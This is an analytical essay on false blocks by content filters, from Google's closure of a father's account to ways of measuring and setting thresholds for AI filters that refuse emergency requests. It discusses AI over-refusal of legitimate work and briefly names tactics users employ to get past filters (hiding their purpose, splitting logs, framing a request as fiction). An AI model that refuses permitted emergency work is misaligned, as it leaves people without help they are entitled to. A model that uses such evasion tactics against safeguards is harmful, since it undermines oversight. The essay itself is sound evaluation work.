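In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco, named only as Mark, whose toddler had a painful swelling in his groin. In February 2021, when the pandemic kept most people away from clinics, Mark's wife booked an emergency video appointment for the next morning, and a nurse asked for photographs in advance. The couple took them on Mark's Android phone and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

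The phone had also copied the photographs to Google Photos. Google looks for child sexual abuse images by comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known images and by using a classifier to find new ones. Mark's photographs were new, so the classifier described in 9to5Google's *Google locked parent’s account over medical photos of their child* must have flagged them, although some reports mention the fingerprint tool PhotoDNA. Two days after taking the photographs, Mark learned that Google had disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal.

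TechSpot reports that Mark, who had worked as a software engineer on a similar detection tool, assumed a human reviewer would see the mistake. Google rejected his appeal. He had lost his email, his contacts and the pictures of his son's first years. He had also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company, so he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts.

Google had meanwhile reported Mark to the US clearing house for such cases, which passed the report to the police. Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse* reports that officers obtained warrants for his messages, searches, location data and files, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Their investigator couldn't reach him by phone because his number no longer worked. When Mark learned the result, ten months after the photographs, he sent Google the police report,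 but Google refused again.

EFF, a US digital-rights group, describes a second father, Cassio in Houston, whom Google accused within a day of accusing Mark. His son's doctor had also asked for photographs, and the police cleared him as well.

#### What the reviewers had in front of them

Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the people who reviewed Mark's photographs had seen no rash or redness, TechSpot reports. Paediatricians train the reviewers to look for such signs, but no doctor examines the individual case. Lilley added that a further search of the account had found a six-month-old video of a child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember the video but guessed that he had filmed his wife and son waking up one morning.

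The rarity of innocent cases could explain the first decision. Google identified 287,368 instances of suspected abuse in the first half of 2021, and reviewers who see real abuse all day will expect more of it. But innocent cases may be more common in such queues than people expect. EFF notes that when LinkedIn checked 75 accounts it had reported in the EU, it confirmed abuse material in only 31.

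Missing information explains the initial mistake better than reviewer fatigue does. The photographs were innocent because a nurse had requested them, and a reviewer could not have learned that from the images, even after an hour of study. Both explanations fit the later refusals less well. Google had the police report by then, and a reviewer is unlikely to have overlooked it out of tiredness. The company seems to have decided that restoring a possible abuser's account was worse than keeping an innocent man out of his, even with strong evidence of innocence. If so, a more attentive reviewer following the same rule would also have refused him.

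Neither father got his account back, though one recovered some of the data that Google had given the police, according to an update in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. A mother in Colorado regained hers after four months, once the Times had raised her case with Google.

Google now says that a person reviews all newly identified material before the company acts, and that the company considers context and may issue a warning or partially restrict an account instead of closing it. Users can appeal twice and add information the second time. These rules would have given Mark a better chance if reviewers had given weight to what he sent. But a human also checked his case, and he could add a police report, so the written procedure alone isn't much reassurance.

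Mark's son got treatment on time because Google's filter acted on the stored copy, not on the message to the doctor. The harm came afterwards, when Google closed Mark's account. By contrast, an AI filter that blocked Mark's question would act before any help arrived.

### What users learn from false blocks

Users learn from false alarms as reviewers do, but there is little evidence about what they learn. A user may first try rewording the request. That often fails, as it did for most of the rare-disease questions that Okonkwo and colleagues reworded. Campbell and colleagues found that a truthful statement of authority made refusal more likely. A user who keeps trying may find that it works better to hide the purpose, split an attack log into harmless-looking pieces or call it fiction. Attackers use the same tactics, so if many defenders adopted them, their requests would look more like abuse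 and would be harder for any filter to distinguish from it.

Users can also start to ignore notices that appear too often. When Fable 5 switched models for nearly half of ordinary health questions, a regular user had good reason to stop reading the message announcing the switch. If people respond to notices as Bliss's volunteers responded to alarms, they may skip the one that gives a poison centre's phone number.

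Other users leave. In a forum post titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a member of a banned organisation wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or satellites had caused the ban, and concluded, "We can’t know and can’t avoid it." The member also asked whether a business can rely on such a service for its daily work. This is one unverified account, but Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion when it advised defenders to keep a model of their own.

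Moving to another model may be sensible for the user, but it makes the provider's figures look better than they should. If half of all incident responders stopped sending their logs to a commercial model, its filter would block half as many emergencies, even though the filter hadn't changed.

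## How to measure false blocks in emergencies and set a threshold

Users who give up after a false block are missing from the provider's figures, so the provider has to test its filter deliberately on emergency requests to learn how it treats them. To decide how many false blocks are acceptable, the provider then has to estimate both the harm they cause and the harm from the abuse that a looser filter would let through.

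### How many emergencies a test needs

If a filter blocks none of n genuine emergency requests, the provider can be 95% confident that the true block rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 requests, the limit is about 1%. The rule reflects the warning that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) credits this warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

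Standard software can wrongly suggest that the rate is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that an ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gives a range of 0 to 0 when the sample contains no events. The paper's two-sided interval has an upper end of about 3.7/n, so 300 results with no events can be reported as "below 1.2%" using that interval or "below 1%" using another method.

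A good filter can fail this test. If its true block rate is 0.5%, it will block at least one of 300 requests 78% of the time. The provider then needs about 475 requests in total to show a rate below 1% with one block, or about 630 with two. Testing several kinds of emergency also requires more requests, because each kind is another chance to see no blocks by luck. For M kinds, with n requests of each and no blocks, Colombi and colleagues give an upper limit on the block rate of ln(M/0.05)/n that holds for all kinds at once. With ten kinds, the provider needs about 530 requests of each to show rates below 1%.

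Far fewer than 300 cases are enough to show that a filter is bad. If it blocks 18 of 30 emergencies, the 95% interval for the true block rate is 41% to 77%.

Random traffic is an impractical source of test cases. If one request in 100,000 is an emergency, finding 300 emergencies means reviewing about 30 million messages. A reviewer who wrongly labelled one in 1,000 of the other messages as an emergency would add about 30,000 false emergencies to the 300 real ones.

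A filter that blocks no emergencies in testing can still block many in a large product. Rose (2026) warns in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use. At the same base rate, a provider with a billion requests a day would receive 10,000 emergencies a day, and a filter that blocked 1% of them would block 100.

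### Where the test cases can come from

The most realistic test cases are requests from past emergencies. Incident-response firms, hospitals and poison centres could supply them after removing patient data and working passwords. Such a collection will contain too many organisations that keep good records and too few small ones, such as dental practices. Requests that people reconstruct afterwards are also tidier than what a technician types during an emergency. If the filter treats all requests from the same breach alike, 300 requests from 30 breaches give only 30 independent results. If the filter blocks none of them, the test shows only that the block rate is below about 10%.

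The label "emergency" has to come from what actually happened in the case, not from the wording of the request. In OpenAI's tests of partial answers, Yuan and colleagues used a model to classify each user's intent from the prompt alone, and they acknowledge that it sometimes labeled a dual-use prompt malicious. An emergency test labeled this way would leave out the real emergencies that look most like attacks, which are the cases it is meant to measure.

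Matched pairs are requests that differ only in purpose, such as the same malicious script sent with one line from either a responder or an extortionist. They show whether a filter reacts to the stated purpose. They can't give a realistic block rate, because the person who writes the harmless version decides how hard it is to recognize as harmless. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used a language model to write 200 such pairs. Models almost never refused harmless prompts that openly asked about protection, so the paper used ambiguous requests instead, which models refused about 18–20% of the time. A filter that does well on matched pairs can also be easy to fool, because an attacker can type the responder's line.

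Oversampling makes real traffic more usable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A classifier scores each item for risk, and the system samples risky items more often. The system weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes a similar method, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

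An unbiased estimate can still miss very rare events most of the time. Suppose a classifier for signs of an emergency puts 240 of the 300 emergencies into a group of 30,000 messages. Reviewers read that whole group and one in 1,000 of the remaining 30 million messages. The remainder holds 60 emergencies, so the reviewers have about a 6% chance of finding any, and each one they found would count as 1,000. The estimate is right on average, but about 94% of the time it leaves out those 60 people. Their messages look least like emergencies, such as the one from the technician who types only "what is this".

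Somebody must also label 60,000 messages. Pinterest uses a language model, which Dobi and colleagues say cut labelling time by a factor of about 15 and cost by a factor of more than 10. Suppose a model finds 90% of real emergencies and mislabels 1% of other messages as emergencies. In the group of 30,000, it would mark 216 real emergencies and about 298 other messages. A standard correction can recover the true total of 240 from these figures, but it can't identify which messages were real emergencies, and the provider needs to know this to see which ones its filter blocked. A person would therefore have to check the 514 marked messages, which is feasible.

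Reports from blocked users are the easiest data to collect and may reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test. They can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many blocked users didn't report. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between user reports and how common violations were. Emergencies probably make this worse, since the people a false block harms most are the least likely to have time to report it. The block rate is therefore best measured on the collected cases, with traffic samples and user reports used to find what the collection lacks.

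### What each mistake costs

Applying the cost-weighted rule requires knowing how much extra harm each mistake causes, compared with what would have happened anyway. Anthropic has drafted a scale that makes this comparison for abuse. It grades techniques for getting past a cybersecurity filter from 0 to 4, based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other three criteria.

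The harm from missed abuse can fall even if the model and the filter stay the same, so an estimate from last year may be too high. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have helped attackers a great deal. The same output would give them nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

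A provider also needs to estimate the harm from false blocks, which varies with the delay they cause. A parent who sees a poison centre's number in the refusal may lose only a minute or two, while the hospital technician could lose the night. The estimate depends on what people do after a block, how long that takes and how much harm each hour does. The provider can ask blocked users what they did next. To measure the delay, it could run a breach exercise in which half of the teams get an assistant that refuses, and compare how long each team takes to list the stolen passwords.

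Harm per hour is harder to estimate, but insurers and response firms can compare similar breaches that got faster and slower responses. Trauma researchers make the same kind of comparison. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that severely injured patients are 30% less likely to die within 48 hours if an ambulance takes them straight to a trauma centre. Comparisons between breaches could understate the value of speed, because the worst breaches probably get the fastest response.

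Here is an invented estimate for the hospital. After a block, 70% of technicians get another model working in three hours, and 30% wait eight hours for a specialist, so the average delay is 4.5 hours. If each hour costs $20,000, a false block costs $90,000. On the other side, suppose one answer in 1,000 to an abuser leads to a successful attack that would not otherwise have happened, and an attack costs $1 million. Missed abuse then costs $1,000 on average, so blocking the emergency is 90 times as bad. (A real estimate would include deaths and injuries as well as money.)

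Any of these figures could be badly wrong, so the provider should calculate the threshold for a range of ratios and report all the results. The table shows thresholds for ratios three times lower and three times higher, with 100 abusive requests for each emergency. It leaves out users who aren't in a hurry. In the middle columns, the filter has only the text, which separates emergencies from abuse by half a standard deviation (a d' of 0.5). In the last two columns, it also has outside evidence, such as the account's history or a call to the hospital's switchboard, which I assume raises d' to 2.

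| Cost of a blocked emergency (missed abuse = 1) | Text only: emergencies blocked | Text only: abuse stopped | With outside evidence: emergencies blocked | With outside evidence: abuse stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 99.6% | 35% | 95% |
| 90 | 48% | 68% | 17% | 85% |
| 270 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 69% |

With text alone, the best threshold ranges from one that blocks nearly every emergency to one that blocks almost none, so a provider that reported only the middle row would hide how little it knew. Outside evidence reduces both kinds of error in that row and makes a wrong estimate of the harm those errors cause much less damaging.

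### Unequal targets in ambulance triage

Paramedics have to decide quickly whether an injured person needs a trauma centre, a hospital equipped for the most serious injuries. Undertriage is the share of seriously injured patients whom they take elsewhere. Overtriage is the share of patients with lesser injuries whom they take to a trauma centre. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the US targets as at most 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage. Trauma systems openly accept more overtriage because undertriage leads to deaths, while overtriage mostly wastes resources.

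Like any pair of error rates, these targets imply that one error is worse than the other by some ratio. Tillmann and colleagues studied 281,268 injured patients in Ontario and found that 13% had severe injuries. If that share applied in the US and the scores followed two normal curves, the targets would imply that undertriage is about 24 times as bad as overtriage.

Actual results are much worse than the undertriage target.

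| | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| US target | 5% or less | 35% or less |
| Review of triage studies, cited by Newgard and colleagues | 14–34% | 12–31% |
| Ontario, 2009–2020 | 63.5% | 12.3% |
| Norway, 2023 | 24.0% | not given |
| One Swiss trauma centre | 20% | 76% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because studies define the errors differently. The Norwegian figure, from *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, covers seriously injured patients whom no trauma team met on arrival. The Swiss figures, from *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, cover decisions to call out the trauma team. The American College of Surgeons' *Half of Critically Injured Patients First Seen at Level III or Non-Trauma* (2025) reports that a third of severely injured patients in the United States first go to hospitals with limited or no trauma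 services, and that 58% of those patients never transfer to a higher-level centre.

*Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets either the US limit on undertriage or the looser Dutch limit of 10% while keeping overtriage acceptable. This is probably because paramedics can't learn enough at the roadside. Meeting both US targets requires a d' of about 2.0, but the middle of the ranges in the review corresponds to about 1.5. At that level, cutting undertriage to 5% would raise overtriage to about 56%. Distance to a trauma centre, which no triage rule can change, also matters.

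Some triage methods would transfer well to AI filters. The Swiss researchers calculated the effect of dropping or tightening individual criteria. Dropping the criterion that calls the trauma team for car and truck passengers because of the type of accident would avoid 257 needless calls and miss eight more severe injuries, or 32 calls avoided for each added miss. Tightening the criterion for reduced consciousness would avoid only 28 calls and miss nine more severe injuries. The first change is at least debatable, but the second would avoid too few calls to justify the added misses. An AI company could similarly switch off each part of its filter in turn and count how many more emergency requests it answered and how much more abuse it missed.

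The US panel used to require that at least 20% of patients who met a new criterion were seriously injured, but that share depends on how common serious injuries are. It now uses measures such as the likelihood ratio, and considers dropping a criterion whose ratio is between 1.0 and 1.5 in several studies. An AI company could use the same test on signals such as attack commands, which are probably about as common in emergency requests as in abuse.

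Triage also shows why one test isn't enough. In Ontario, a new guideline immediately cut undertriage by 15.2%, but undertriage then rose by 2.4% a year. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to audit both error rates, review every death and give ambulance services feedback. A new edition, released in October 2026, takes effect a year later.

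The precedent shows that a profession can publish two unequal limits, explain the reason and admit that it isn't meeting them, but it doesn't settle which error an AI filter should limit more tightly. Somebody worried about weapons would compare undertriage to missed abuse, while an incident responder would compare it to a blocked emergency request. The comparison is also imperfect because an overtriaged patient still gets treatment, while a blocked user may get no help.

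### Does catastrophic harm justify almost any number of false blocks?

Suppose that answering one abusive request adds a one-in-ten-million chance of an attack that kills a million people. Each such answer then causes 0.1 expected deaths. Suppose also that one in 100 blocked emergencies ends in a death that an answer would have prevented. Each false block then causes 0.01 expected deaths, a tenth as many. If there are 100 abusive requests for each emergency, answering everyone causes 1,000 times as many expected deaths as refusing everyone.

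This argument is serious because, on these figures, a provider could be right to block every emergency request. Nobody can rule out a risk of one in ten million, least of all for a new model whose abilities its developer is still discovering. An attacker has to succeed only once, nobody can undo the harm, and most people the filter blocks can look for help elsewhere.

The weakest part is the chance that one answer matters, which is the product of several chances that people can examine separately. Perhaps one abuser in 10,000 wants to kill on that scale and has the means, one in 100 of those lacks only the step in the answer, and one in ten of those can't get it elsewhere. The product is one in ten million, so the figure isn't absurd for the most dangerous biology. But if an open-weight model gives the same answer, the last factor is close to zero, and so is the expected toll, however many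 people the attack would kill. Anthropic ran this kind of check on the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension and found that weaker models could do the same work.

The size of the worst case also depends on the topic. An answer about lethal doses of iron might lead to one death, not a million. If that happens once in 1,000 abusive requests, and there are two abusers for each frightened parent, helping all three people would result in 0.002 expected deaths and refusing them would result in 0.01, so the provider should help. A single strict threshold for every topic would treat a question about iron tablets as cautiously as one that could lead to a pandemic. Separate limits are practical, as Anthropic showed in August when it changed Fable's biology filter to let through many more harmless questions while still blocking dual-use ones.

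False blocks can also cause deaths, possibly many. A doctor treating the first victims of a nerve agent, or trying to identify a strange infection, may ask the same questions as someone planning an attack, and a delay could let an outbreak spread. Deaths in more ordinary emergencies also add up. If a stricter filter blocks 10,000 more emergencies a year and one in 100 ends in an avoidable death, 100 more people die each year. To offset those deaths, the filter would have to lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by at least 0.01 percentage points. A weapons filter might do that, but someone has to justify the estimate.

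The relevant comparison for a strict filter is also with a slightly stricter one, rather than with no filter. In the worked example, raising the share of abuse stopped from 95% to 99% raises the share of emergencies blocked from 87% to 97%, and of ordinary requests from 9% to 25%. Each further gain in abuse stopped adds more false blocks than the last.

I think the argument holds for a few topics where the worst case is enormous and the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. On those topics, verified access and partial answers help people in emergencies better than a looser threshold would. The argument fails for most of cybersecurity and nearly all questions about household poisons.

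### A procedure for one domain

These steps apply the method to requests to explain a malicious file or an attack log, using the hospital's cost estimate.

1. Define an emergency and abuse in writing before looking at any results. Here, an emergency is a request from someone responding to a live breach, which is work that Anthropic's own list counts as benign.

2. Collect one request from each of 300 past breaches, and make sure that small organisations are among them. Collect abusive requests from accounts whose purpose investigators have confirmed. Keep a separate set of both kinds for choosing the threshold, because a filter will look better than it is on the cases that someone used to tune it.

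3. Run every case through the whole product, including the model's own refusals, any fallback and the apps that customers use. Record whether the user gets a usable answer and how long it takes.

4. Estimate the extra harm from each mistake, with a low, a middle and a high figure. In this example, a blocked emergency is 30, 90 or 270 times as bad as missed abuse.

5. Estimate the odds for this domain, not for all traffic. The example assumes 100 abusive requests for each emergency. Oversampling can improve that guess.

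6. Calculate the best threshold for each cost estimate and report the error rates for all of them, as in the table above. If the results swing as widely as they do for text alone, look for better evidence before arguing about the threshold.

7. Compare different responses as well as different thresholds. Take the middle cost estimate, and count the total harm for one emergency and 100 abusive requests, with each missed case of abuse as 1. Refusing above the best text-only threshold costs about 76. Adding outside evidence cuts that to 30. Giving everybody a partial answer that costs the responder 20% of the value and leaves abusers 10% of the harm comes to 28, with no outside evidence at all. The best combination uses outside evidence and two thresholds, with full answers for low scores, partial answers in the middle and refusals only for the highest scores. It costs about 17. It gives 58%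 of responders a full answer and 40% a partial one, and refuses 2%. Of the abusers, 4% get a full answer, 46% get a partial one and 51% get nothing.

8. Publish a limit for each error, such as refusing no more than 5% of emergencies and giving full answers to no more than 5% of abusers. Then check the limits on the 300 breaches. If the filter refuses seven of them, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 4.4%, which meets the first limit. The abuse cases need the same check.

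9. Repeat the test with new cases after every change to the model or the filter, and at least once a year even if nothing has changed, because attackers' other tools will have. Between tests, review every false block that came before serious harm, as trauma centres review every death.
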